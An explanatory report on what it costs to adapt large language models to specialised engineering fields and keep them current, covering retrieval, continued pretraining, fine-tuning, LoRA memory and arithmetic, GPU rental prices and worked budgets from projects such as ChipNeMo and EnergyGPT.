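# The cost of adapting large language models to specialised engineering work and keeping them up to date

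## What adapting a model to an engineering field involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train these models mostly on public writing, so a general model can answer broad questions about bridge design or circuit theory but still fail to use a company's own design software or apply a standard that changed last year. Adapting the model means supplying the missing material, either by including it with each question or by training the model further, and the costs of these two methods differ greatly.

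### How developers make a language model

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. It processes text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. A common word is often a single token, while a command name from a design tool may be split into several. To generate text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again.

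Pretraining gives the parameters their values. The training software takes a stretch of existing text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the right token becomes likelier. The quantity it tries to reduce is the loss:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in the text. A token that the model assigned a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.6. Training on billions or trillions of such examples produces a base model, which continues text fluently but needs more training before it answers questions reliably.

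Almost no engineering organisation can afford this first stage, so engineering projects begin with a model that somebody else has trained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of processors for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training from scratch on a smaller scale does not help much either. *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts* (Peña and Herbold, 2026) compared training from scratch with further training of an existing model, using issues, commit messages and developer discussions under matched budgets. Further training did better in nearly all cases, although its gains over the unadapted model were small and mostly inconclusive.

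### Ways to fit a model to a field

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts adaptation methods by whether they change the model's weights. Prompting and retrieval leave the weights unchanged.

Prompting means writing an input that states the task in the field's own terms, sets out the steps and gives a few worked examples. *Domain adaptation of large language models for geotechnical applications* (Fan, Liu and Chen, 2025) describes a case in which worked examples in the prompt allowed general models to draw geological cross-sections from sparse borehole data. Finding a wording that works takes trial and error, and the model has to process the full prompt with every question.

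Retrieval finds passages relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input. The software first cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the question the same way and fetches the passages whose lists are most similar. In *ChipNeMo*, Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023) at the chip maker NVIDIA tested an assistant for chip designers on about 1,800 documents. They cut these into 67,000 passages of roughly 512 characters, and the software fetched eight per question. Updating such a system can be as simple as replacing a file. Retrieval works less well when a question matches no single passage, and Liu and colleagues considered such questions more typical of what engineers ask.

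Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive pretraining, changes the model's weights. It resumes next-token training on raw text from the field, such as manuals, specifications, source code and bug reports. This text needs no labels, but according to Fan and colleagues it typically has to include hundreds of thousands to millions of documents. Training on new material can cause a model to lose earlier abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in general or older data, called replay, guards against this. NVIDIA's team drew about nine per cent of its training tokens from Wikipedia and public code for this purpose.

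Supervised fine-tuning uses example inputs paired with the desired outputs, for instance a task described in English and the script that carries it out. For a question q and an answer a, the loss becomes

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

so that only the tokens of the answer count and the question serves as context. Continued pretraining gives a model the vocabulary and patterns of a field, and fine-tuning then shows it the form a useful answer takes. A narrow task may need few examples: Fan and colleagues cite a Dutch model that sorts borehole descriptions by type of rock or soil, for which about 2,500 labelled samples were enough.

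Projects often chain these stages. In *ChipLingo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) began with continued pretraining on documentation for more than 50 electronic design automation (EDA) tools, the software engineers use to design chips, then did supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers. This training made the model rely more on its weights and less on the passages it was given, so they added a third round with retrieved passages in the training inputs, some correct, some incomplete and some irrelevant. The order of the stages also matters. When Liu and colleagues ran continued pretraining on a model already trained for chat, the result was useless for their intended tasks.

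Either kind of training can update every parameter (full fine-tuning) or freeze the base model and update only a small set of parameters (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). The best-known parameter-efficient method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds a small set of parameters, called an adapter, to the frozen model.

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This method suits work that a compiler, simulator or test can score, and *How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) applies it to code that describes circuits.

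### What makes engineering text hard for general models

Much engineering work relies on scripts written for one vendor's tool. Cadence's Innovus, which places and wires the components of a chip, is controlled by scripts in a language called Tcl, and a full production flow can need tens of thousands of lines of it. In *iScript*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say general models fail on such scripts because companies keep their scripts private, leaving very few in public training text, and because the commands depend on one another. For example, a placement region has to agree with the floorplan geometry. The best of four general models from 2025 wrote a script that passed the team's functional check on the first attempt in about 15 per cent of tasks. Li and colleagues add that electronic design automation (EDA) tools differ in their command syntax, and that a general model may answer a question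 about one tool with usage from another.

An unpublished specification poses a simpler problem, since no public training set can contain it. NVIDIA's team gathered 23 billion tokens of internal material, including hardware specifications, verification code and entries from the company's bug database. Designers consult such material constantly. According to internal studies at the company, a typical chip designer spends up to 60 per cent of their time on debugging and checklist work, much of which depends on knowing how a particular testbench or build system behaves. Even public knowledge may be scattered. *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports that knowledge about 3D printing polymer composites is spread across journal articles, manufacturers' documents, standards and procedural guides.

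Language models make errors with numbers and units that are easy to miss. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, had a newcomer to the field build a simulation of graphene growth with two general assistants. One assistant entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams. The other set the speed of the incoming gas at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45, and nobody noticed for thirteen more prompts because this kind of error does not stop the solver. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, a 2026 study of college-level science problems, 35.7 per cent of the language models' failures missed the true value by more than a hundredfold, which suggests a wrong unit or exponent.

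Pairing a model with an ordinary numerical solver can reduce numerical errors without further training. In *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave six general models 100 equations from fields such as pipe flow and diode circuits. When the models were asked for the number directly, their average errors ranged from 77 to 126 per cent of the true value. When they wrote down only the equation and a starting guess, and a solver did the rest, the average errors fell to between 23 and 30 per cent. Those models date from 2025, so the exact figures will be out of date, but the same division of labour is still in use. In the system that Jeon and colleagues built, solver code produces every failure probability. An organisation that needs exact numbers has to pay for that surrounding software whether or not it trains a model.

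Engineering standards change, and old versions stay in circulation. The Eurocodes, Europe's common rules for structural design, are moving from their first generation to their second. The Irish standards body, NSAI (2026), plans to publish the whole second generation by the end of March 2027, a year before the first is withdrawn across Europe on 30 March 2028. In the United Kingdom, both generations have been available since 2023, and BSI, the British standards body, advises users to treat the first as the applicable one until the 2028 withdrawal date unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise. The right answer to a question about a beam therefore depends on the country and the date, and a model trained on both generations cannot reliably choose between them unless someone supplies that information.

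Retrieval alone is not enough when a system must also identify which version of a rule is in force. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, assembled 198,553 change requests to the 3GPP standards, which govern mobile networks. In the security-related specifications, a clause has about 16 versions on average and 118 at most. Searching by similar wording cannot distinguish a superseded version from its replacement, because the two read almost alike. Dong and colleagues had to record which version replaced which, and when, before their system could find the rule in force on a given date.

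### Rented and open-weight models

Customers usually use the most capable current general models, known as frontier models, through an API (application programming interface), which lets them send text to the model and receive text back. Prompting and retrieval work well this way, but the vendor keeps the weights, so customers can train the model further only as far as the vendor allows. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will no longer be able to start training jobs there from 6 January 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, and a firm that fine-tuned it will then lose its adapted version unless it can arrange dedicated capacity.

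With an open-weight model, the organisation downloads the parameters and can run and further train them on its own machines. It can use any of the methods above and keep the resulting model for as long as it likes. It must also pay for the hardware, staff and maintenance that an API price would otherwise cover.

### Why firms train their own

Confidentiality is usually the first consideration. *From Language-Specific to Cross-DSL* (2026) points out that rented models require an organisation to send its data to an outside cloud, whereas a local model leaves the data under its control. This can be enough to make a chip maker with unreleased designs choose a local model. However, confidentiality does not by itself justify training a model, since a firm can host an unadapted open-weight model on its own premises and attach retrieval to it.

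Cost per query is a better argument for training. A small model needs far less computing per answer than a large one, and adaptation may bring it up to the larger model's quality on a few tasks. The saving grows with the number of queries. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) puts the price of a server for a busy hospital at about a sixth of one year's API charges, but the comparison counts only the hardware and uses prices for GPT-4o, which OpenAI is about to retire.

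Smaller models also run faster. NVIDIA's adapted 13-billion-parameter model fitted in the memory of a single graphics processor, while the 70-billion-parameter model the team compared it with did not.

The last reason is that public text lacks some of the necessary knowledge, which training can provide and retrieval may not. Liu and colleagues gave the larger general model hand-picked documentation for two tools. It coped with the tool that used Python, which is common in public code, but did poorly with the one that used Tcl. The test had only ten tasks per tool and used a model from 2023. Still, a plausible explanation is that a page of documentation can supply a missing command, but a model with little exposure to the language may still be unable to write a working program around it.

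### Adapting once and adapting continually

A one-off adaptation trains the model once and then leaves its weights unchanged. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls the result a fixed snapshot of knowledge, in contrast to a retrieval store, which can keep growing. Continual fine-tuning repeats the training as new manuals, revised standards and corrected answers arrive, starting each round from the previous round's weights. Developers of general models already use it to keep large models current without repeating pretraining. Each round risks catastrophic forgetting, so the model needs testing again. If a better base model appears, the organisation has to choose between staying on the old one and repeating the adaptation on the new one.

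The total cost of ownership covers everything an adapted system costs over its life:

- Training compute: processor time for the training runs, counted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor used for one hour).
- Data: collecting, cleaning and licensing text, and writing or correcting example answers.
- Staff and trial runs: the people who build the system, and the experiments that come before the final run.
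- Serving: the hardware, electricity and operation needed to answer questions every day.
- Updating: new training rounds, fresh documents for retrieval, and moves to newer base models.
- Checking: tests before release and after each change, and engineers' time to review the output.

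## How the computing bill for training is worked out

Training compute is the easiest part of the total cost of ownership to estimate in advance, because the calculation requires only four figures. The size of the model and the amount of training text determine the amount of arithmetic. Dividing that by the speed of the GPUs gives the number of GPU-hours, and multiplying GPU-hours by the hourly rental price gives the cost in dollars.

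### Counting the operations

Most of a model's parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. For each token, the GPU multiplies each of these parameters by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. The forward pass, which produces the model's prediction, therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter for every token.

In training, a backward pass follows, which works from the loss back towards the input. At every matrix the GPU does two calculations. It multiplies the error signal by the number that the parameter received, which gives the direction in which to shift that parameter. It also multiplies the error signal by the parameter itself, which gives the error signal for the layer before. Each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition per parameter, so the backward pass costs about 4 operations and the total comes to 6:

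Operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. Updating the parameters also takes some arithmetic, but only once per batch, which can hold a million tokens, so the rule leaves it out.

A document's tokens count towards D each time the model trains on them. For ChipNeMo, NVIDIA's chip-design model, Liu and colleagues collected 4.5 billion tokens of documentation but trained on 8.2 billion, because they used these files several times. In supervised fine-tuning, D includes the questions as well as the answers, since the model processes both.

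The rule also ignores attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the earlier ones in the same stretch of text. This work grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, attention adds about 7 per cent to the total at 4,096 tokens and 13 per cent at 8,192. At 131,072 tokens, the longest input the model accepts, attention would take about twice as much arithmetic as everything else combined. The rule is accurate enough for manuals cut into pieces of a few thousand tokens, but its estimate is too low for training on very long inputs.

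For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process each token. Such a model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token in the forward or backward pass. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, so training it takes about as much arithmetic as training a 17-billion-parameter dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. The GPUs still have to hold all 397 billion parameters in memory.

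### From operations to GPU-hours

NVIDIA rates its A100, a GPU from 2020, at 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic normally used for training. The H100, from 2022, reaches about 989 trillion. No training run keeps up these peak speeds. The GPUs wait for numbers to arrive from memory, exchange results with one another and pause while the software saves a copy of the model. To save memory, many runs also discard intermediate results and compute them again later, which the 6 does not include. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that remains for useful work:

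GPU-hours = (6 × N × D) ÷ (3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the one uncertain quantity here. It depends on the software, the network between the GPUs and the skill of whoever sets up the run. An organisation can measure it by training for a few minutes and counting the tokens processed per second.

### Testing the formula on ChipNeMo

ChipNeMo is a good test because Liu and colleagues published its token counts and GPU-hours side by side, though it dates from 2023 and its base models are long out of date. They wanted one model for three jobs: answering hardware engineers' questions, writing scripts for two timing-analysis tools, and summarising bug reports. They started from Meta's Llama 2 in two sizes, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and added tokens for common chip-design terms to its vocabulary. Continued pretraining then updated every parameter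 over 24.1 billion tokens, in 23,200 steps of about a million tokens each. The last step was supervised fine-tuning on 128,000 general chat examples and about 1,100 examples written by NVIDIA's experts. All the training ran on 128 A100 GPUs.

| GPU-hours | Original pretraining by Meta | Continued pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 184,320 | 2,620 | 90 |
| 13B model | 368,640 | 4,940 | 160 |

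For the 13B model, the formula gives 6 × 13 billion × 24.1 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. A100s running at peak speed could have done 5.5 × 10²¹ in the 4,940 GPU-hours used, so utilisation was about 34 per cent. The same calculation also gives 34 per cent for the 7B model. This match supports the formula, which predicts equal utilisation if both models were trained with the same software on the same machines. One figure alone would not test it, since any number of hours implies some utilisation. For Meta's original pretraining of the 13B model on 2 trillion tokens, the calculation gives 38 per cent.

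Continued pretraining took less than 1.5 per cent of the GPU-hours of the original pretraining. The whole saving comes from using less text: 24.1 billion tokens, or 1.2 per cent of the original 2 trillion. Per token, continued pretraining that updates all parameters takes as much computing as training from scratch, so an organisation with ten times as much text would need ten times as many GPU-hours. A vocabulary that splits technical terms into fewer tokens reduces the GPU-hours needed. The tokens NVIDIA added to the vocabulary cut the token count of its text by at most 3.3 per cent, which saves about 160 GPU-hours on the 13B run, as many as the whole fine-tuning stage used.

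The fine-tuning was less efficient than the pretraining. Even if all 129,000 examples had filled the 4,096-token limit, utilisation on the 13B model would have been only 23 per cent. A likely reason is that chat examples are short and vary in length, so part of each batch is padding. The stage was so small that the inefficiency added little to the total computing bill.

### A smaller run and a larger one

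EnergyGPT is closer to what a small organisation could attempt. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) adapted Llama 3.1-8B to the energy sector on four A100s. Full fine-tuning took about six days, or 576 GPU-hours, roughly a fifth of what ChipNeMo's 7B model needed for continued pretraining. The two models are almost the same size and were trained on the same type of GPU, so the difference comes from the amount of training text.

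The corpus held about 2.17 billion tokens, but the model processed more than that because Chebbi and Kolade cut each document into overlapping pairs of passages, with the first passage as the input and the next as the desired output. Training stopped after 3,040 steps of 256 pairs each. At up to about 4,096 tokens per pair, the total was at most about 3.2 billion tokens and 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which puts utilisation at no more than about 24 per cent. The team had split every layer of the model across the four GPUs, which therefore had to exchange results constantly. This may explain part of the gap to NVIDIA's 34 per cent.

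NVIDIA's *Applying Specialized LLMs with Reasoning Capabilities to Accelerate Battery Research* describes a much larger project, in which the battery company SES AI adapted Llama 3.1 70B to rank candidate chemicals for battery electrolytes. Continued pretraining on 17 million scientific documents used 128 H100s for 144 hours, or 18,432 GPU-hours. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4,096 GPU-hours, and a final stage of training on worked reasoning examples took 768.

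The same formula can be used to estimate tokens from GPU-hours. At a utilisation of 34 to 40 per cent, SES AI's continued pretraining would have covered roughly 53 to 63 billion tokens. Its model was more than five times as large as ChipNeMo's 13B model and its training text more than twice as long, so the run needed at least twelve times as much arithmetic. It took less than four times as many GPU-hours because SES AI's H100s are about three times as fast as ChipNeMo's A100s.

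NVIDIA puts this stage at about 1.5 per cent of the original pretraining compute, which cannot be right. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Processing 1.5 per cent of those tokens would take 9.5 × 10²² operations, but 128 H100s running at peak speed for 144 hours can do only 6.6 × 10²². The true share was probably closer to 0.4 per cent.

### What a GPU-hour costs in late 2026

CoreWeave, a large GPU rental company, charges $21.60 an hour for a server with eight A100s and $49.24 an hour for one with eight H100s, according to its public price list, *Instance Pricing*. That is $2.70 an hour per A100 and $6.16 per H100. The table applies these prices to the main training stage of each project.

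| Run | Parameters | Tokens processed | GPU-hours | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipNeMo 7B | 7 billion | 24.1 billion | 2,620 (A100) | $7,100 |
| ChipNeMo 13B | 13 billion | 24.1 billion | 4,940 (A100) | $13,300 |
| EnergyGPT | 8 billion | up to 3.2 billion (estimate) | 576 (A100) | $1,600 |
| SES AI | 70 billion | 53–63 billion (estimate) | 18,432 (H100) | $113,500 |

The newer H100 GPU costs more per hour than the A100 but less per operation. CoreWeave charges 2.3 times as much for an H100, but its peak speed is 3.2 times as high. At the same utilisation, ChipNeMo's 13B run would cost about $9,600 on H100s. The H100s would stop being cheaper only if their utilisation fell below about 25 per cent.

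Many customers pay less than the list price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of transactions at specialised GPU rental companies stood at $2.74 per H100-hour, while the median advertised price across 36 listings was $3.53. At the transaction price, SES AI's continued pretraining would cost about $50,500, less than half the figure in the table. Its three stages together would cost about $64,000, compared with $143,000 at CoreWeave's list price.

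Rental prices also change quickly, and can rise even as hardware ages. The trading platform Ornn put the H100 at $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price probably rose because a shortage of newer chips sent buyers back to the H100, which was released four years earlier. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the newer B200 reached $9.52 in late November. That is more than CoreWeave's list price of $8.60, so a buyer may not find capacity at the published price.

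Reserving GPUs in advance fixes their price for one training run, but the price may change before the next. Amazon Web Services (AWS) regularly updates its prices for reserved GPUs according to supply and demand (AWS, *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*). One change raised the price of an eight-GPU server in most regions by 15 per cent, from $34.61 to $39.80 an hour (ITPro, *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*). A budget for next year's retraining therefore needs some margin for price increases.

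### Paying by the token

Some companies run the training on their own GPUs and charge for each token. One is Thinking Machines, whose service is called Tinker. It trains only LoRA adapters, which skip part of the arithmetic of full training. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* gives these training prices:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Price per million training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
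| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | $0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 9 billion | $1.46 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | $4.10 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | $1.18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | $6.60 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 17 billion | $1.50 |

The formula allows these prices to be compared with the cost of renting GPUs. At 34 per cent utilisation, one H100 processes about 25 million tokens an hour in full training of an 8-billion-parameter model. Training therefore costs $0.14 per million tokens at October's median advertised rental price and $0.24 at CoreWeave's list price. Tinker charges $0.44 per million tokens for Qwen3-8B, which is two to three times as much, although its training requires less arithmetic.

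However, the rental figures assume that the GPU is always training. A team that rents by the hour also pays while somebody fixes a bug or after a run crashes overnight, whereas a Tinker customer pays nothing for idle time. At the median advertised price, renting is cheaper than Tinker if the GPU is training for more than about a third of the rented hours. At CoreWeave's list price, the threshold is a little over half. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) puts it at 40 to 50 per cent. Huynh writes for Beam, which rents out GPUs, but the estimate falls between the other two results.

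Per-token prices follow the formula only loosely. Qwen3.5-9B costs more than three times as much to train as Qwen3-8B, although by the formula it should cost only about an eighth more. Thinking Machines says it prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, and the 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model is indeed far cheaper to train than the dense 27-billion-parameter model. Yet it costs about two and a half times as much per active parameter, perhaps because the GPUs must hold all 35 billion parameters. Inkling 2 Small, the company's own model, costs less than a quarter as much as a Qwen model with the same number of active parameters. Looking up a particular model's price is therefore more reliable than estimating it from the model's size.

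Training on longer inputs costs more per token, as expected from the way attention computation grows with input length. Training Qwen3.8-27B costs $7.46 per million tokens with inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, compared with $4.10 with inputs of up to 64,000. Reinforcement learning adds a charge for the text the model generates in its attempts. For Qwen3-8B, Tinker charges $0.60 per million generated tokens, which is more than it charges for training tokens. Generating a token takes a third of the arithmetic of training on one, but it uses the GPU less efficiently because the model produces one token at a time. The 6 × N × D rule covers only the training part of a reinforcement learning project.

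Tinker also offers a limited choice of models. In June 2026 it dropped all its Llama models, including those that EnergyGPT and SES AI started from. It also withdrew the base version of Qwen3-8B, leaving only a version already trained for chat. This is a problem for continued pretraining, which ruined a chat model in NVIDIA's experiments. The closest base model Tinker still offers is Qwen3.5-9B-Base, at $1.46.

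### A worked bill for a mid-sized firm

Suppose an engineering firm continues pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens of its own reports, specifications and code. That is roughly five million pages of text, a little less than EnergyGPT's corpus. The firm trains every parameter and goes through the text once.

1. The run needs 6 × 8 billion × 2 billion operations, which is 9.6 × 10¹⁹.
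2. An H100 at 34 per cent utilisation does about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 285,000 seconds, or 79 GPU-hours.
4. Full training of a model this size needs more memory than one GPU has, so the firm rents a server with eight. The run takes about ten hours.
5. Ten hours at CoreWeave's list price of $49.24 cost about $490. At the average transaction price of mid-October, the same 79 GPU-hours would cost about $220.

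A real run can exceed this estimate, as EnergyGPT did. The same calculation gives 251 A100-hours for 2 billion tokens, but Chebbi and Kolade needed 576 for a corpus only slightly larger. The overlapping pairs meant the run processed up to 1.6 times as many tokens, and lower utilisation accounts for the rest of the difference. If the firm's run exceeded its estimate by the same proportion, it would need about 180 H100-hours and cost about $1,100 at list price. A prudent budget is therefore $500 to $1,100.

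Supervised fine-tuning adds little to the computing bill. A stage as large as ChipNeMo's, with 129,000 examples, would take about 100 A100 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model and cost about $280. Most firms will have far fewer examples.

Training on 2 billion tokens with Tinker would cost $880 for Qwen3-8B and about $2,900 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Either way, the firm would get a LoRA adapter rather than a fully trained model, and an adapter may not be able to absorb that much new material.

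The size of the model changes the bill far more than the choice of supplier. Fully training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 690 H100-hours and cost $4,300 at list price, if utilisation did not fall across more servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model at the top of Tinker's list, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Training an adapter for it costs $32 per million tokens, so the firm's 2 billion tokens would cost $64,000.

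All these figures are for one successful run. A team usually needs several attempts to find settings that work, but even ten full runs of the 8-billion-parameter model would cost only $5,000 to $11,000 at list price.

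## How low-rank adapters cut memory, and how little they cut computation

Full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 2 billion tokens takes about 79 H100-hours, but a single H100 does not have enough memory for the run. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes most of that memory requirement. But it cuts the arithmetic by at most a third, and some LoRA runs take longer than full fine-tuning.

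### The low-rank update

LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

The matrix W₀ turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers, so it has d_out rows and d_in columns. A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W₀. A compresses the input to r numbers, and B expands those to d_out numbers. The rank r is typically between 8 and 128, while d_in and d_out are in the thousands.

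The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing α by the rank r keeps that strength roughly steady when the rank changes. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments favour setting α to twice the rank.

Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would ever change, because the gradient of each matrix (which determines how training adjusts it) contains the other matrix as a factor.

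A has r × d_in parameters and B has d_out × r, so an adapter for one weight matrix has r(d_in + d_out) parameters. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix in Llama 2 7B, which has 45 million parameters. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 60,416, about 1/750 as many.

Chebbi and Kolade trained both a full version of EnergyGPT, the energy-sector model, and a LoRA version with rank 32 on the query, key and value matrices, which attention uses to compare tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B each of these matrices has 4,096 inputs, and they have 4,096, 1,024 and 1,024 outputs respectively. Treated as one matrix with 6,144 outputs, they need 32 × (4,096 + 6,144) = 327,680 adapter parameters per layer. Over 32 layers that makes 10.5 million, or 0.13 per cent of the model, which matches the figure Chebbi and Kolade report. Three separate adapters per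 layer would have 18.9 million parameters in total, so the count depends on how the software groups the matrices as well as on the rank. Rank-32 adapters on every weight matrix in every layer would have about 84 million parameters, or 1 per cent of the model.

### Memory for each parameter

A training run keeps weights, gradients, optimiser data and activations in GPU memory. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most projects use one called Adam, which tracks two running averages for every parameter it trains. In the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, each trained parameter takes up 16 bytes:

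- 2 bytes for the weight itself, at 16 bits
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a 32-bit copy of the weight, which registers changes too small to show at 16 bits
- 8 bytes for Adam's two averages, at 32 bits each

A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. The adapter's parameters still take 16 bytes each, but there are few of them. QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to about half a byte each. The table applies these figures to two sizes of Llama 3.1, with rank-32 adapters on every matrix in the layers. It leaves out activations and lists the smallest hardware that would work with short inputs.

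| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, memory | 128 GB | 17 GB | 5 GB |
| 8B model, hardware | Two 80 GB H100s | One 24 GB consumer card | One 12 GB consumer card |
| 70B model, memory | 1,120 GB | 147 GB | 42 GB |
| 70B model, hardware | Two servers with eight H100s each | Two H100s | One H100 |

LoRA therefore makes it possible to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer, and QLoRA nearly does the same for a 70-billion-parameter model. He et al. mention that compressing the weights allows models with about 32 billion parameters to be fine-tuned on a consumer GPU. This fits the rule of half a byte per parameter, since the weights would take up 16 GB of a 24 GB card.

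Measured savings can be smaller. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* reports that Llama 2 7B, trained on one example at a time, needed about 60 GB for full fine-tuning and 23 GB for LoRA. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need more than 100 GB, so the 60 GB run seems to have kept everything at 16 bits. This takes 8 bytes per parameter but can lose small weight changes to rounding. The LoRA run used more memory than the rule predicts. The weights take up only about 13 GB of the 23, and most of the rest is probably activations.

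### What activations add

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the GPU keeps for the backward pass. They grow with the amount of text in a batch, whether or not the weights are frozen. LoRA does little to reduce them, since calculating the gradient of A in a layer requires that layer's input. For a single passage of 4,096 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces roughly 20 GB of activations, which is more memory than its frozen weights take up.

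The usual remedy is to store only each layer's input and recompute the rest during the backward pass. For the same passage, the stored inputs take about 1 GB, and the model's scores for 128,256 possible next tokens at every position take about 2 GB more. With recomputation, LoRA training of the 8-billion-parameter model just fits on a 24 GB card, but a longer passage or a larger batch may not. Even with four 80 GB GPUs, Chebbi and Kolade had to limit inputs to 8,192 tokens.

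### Why LoRA saves only a third of the arithmetic

Of the 6 operations per parameter that full fine-tuning takes for every token, 2 belong to the forward pass, 2 carry the error signal back to the layer before, and 2 produce the gradient of the weights. LoRA skips the gradient calculation for frozen weights, but it still needs the error signal. In a 32-layer model, the error signal reaches an adapter in the fifth layer only after passing back through the 27 layers above it. The GPU therefore has to multiply by all of their frozen weights. With N parameters in the base model and N_adapter in the adapter, the total is:

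Operations per token ≈ 4 × N + 6 × N_adapter

For an 8-billion-parameter model with 84 million adapter parameters, this gives 32.5 billion operations per token, 68 per cent of the 48 billion for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, gives a similar figure of about 67 per cent.

The same result follows from the dimensions of a single matrix. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) puts the backward pass of a LoRA layer at d_in × d_out + 2r(d_in + d_out) multiplications per token. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 32, that is 16.8 million for the frozen weights and 0.5 million for the adapter, compared with 33.6 million for full fine-tuning. *DATE-LM* (2025) omits the small adapter terms and concludes that the backward pass takes as much computation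 as the forward pass in LoRA, and twice as much in full fine-tuning.

Adapters add relatively more arithmetic in a mixture-of-experts model, where each expert's matrices are small. In *DR-LoRA* (2026), rank-32 adapters on the experts increased forward-pass operations by 3.1 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent for the dense 8-billion-parameter model. Recomputing activations also reduces LoRA's saving, from a third to a quarter, because repeating the forward pass brings full fine-tuning to about 8N operations and LoRA to about 6N.

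Some estimates put the computation for LoRA at one third of that for full fine-tuning. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) reach this figure when comparing LoRA with CASAL, their method for training a model to acknowledge when it cannot answer a question. They count a forward pass through the whole model but a backward pass through the adapters alone, which omits the 2N operations that carry the error signal through the frozen weights. Including these operations doubles the estimate to two thirds. The omission also leads them to understate CASAL's advantage. They report that CASAL, which trains part of a single layer, needs about 30 times less computation than LoRA, but the corrected ratio is more than 60.

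In training, LoRA adds a few operations to the forward pass but removes far more from the backward pass. He and colleagues therefore make the opposite mistake when they write that it adds operations. Their claim is closer to the truth for running time.

### Measured training times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Long Exposure*, timed each stage of training for OPT-1.3B, an older open-weight model from Meta. LoRA shortened a training step by 18 per cent, from 407 to 335 milliseconds. Nearly all the gain came from the optimiser, which took 2 milliseconds instead of 71 because it had far fewer parameters to update. Based on the operation count, LoRA should have cut the backward pass time by about half, but the time fell only from 224 to 196 milliseconds, and the forward pass became slower.

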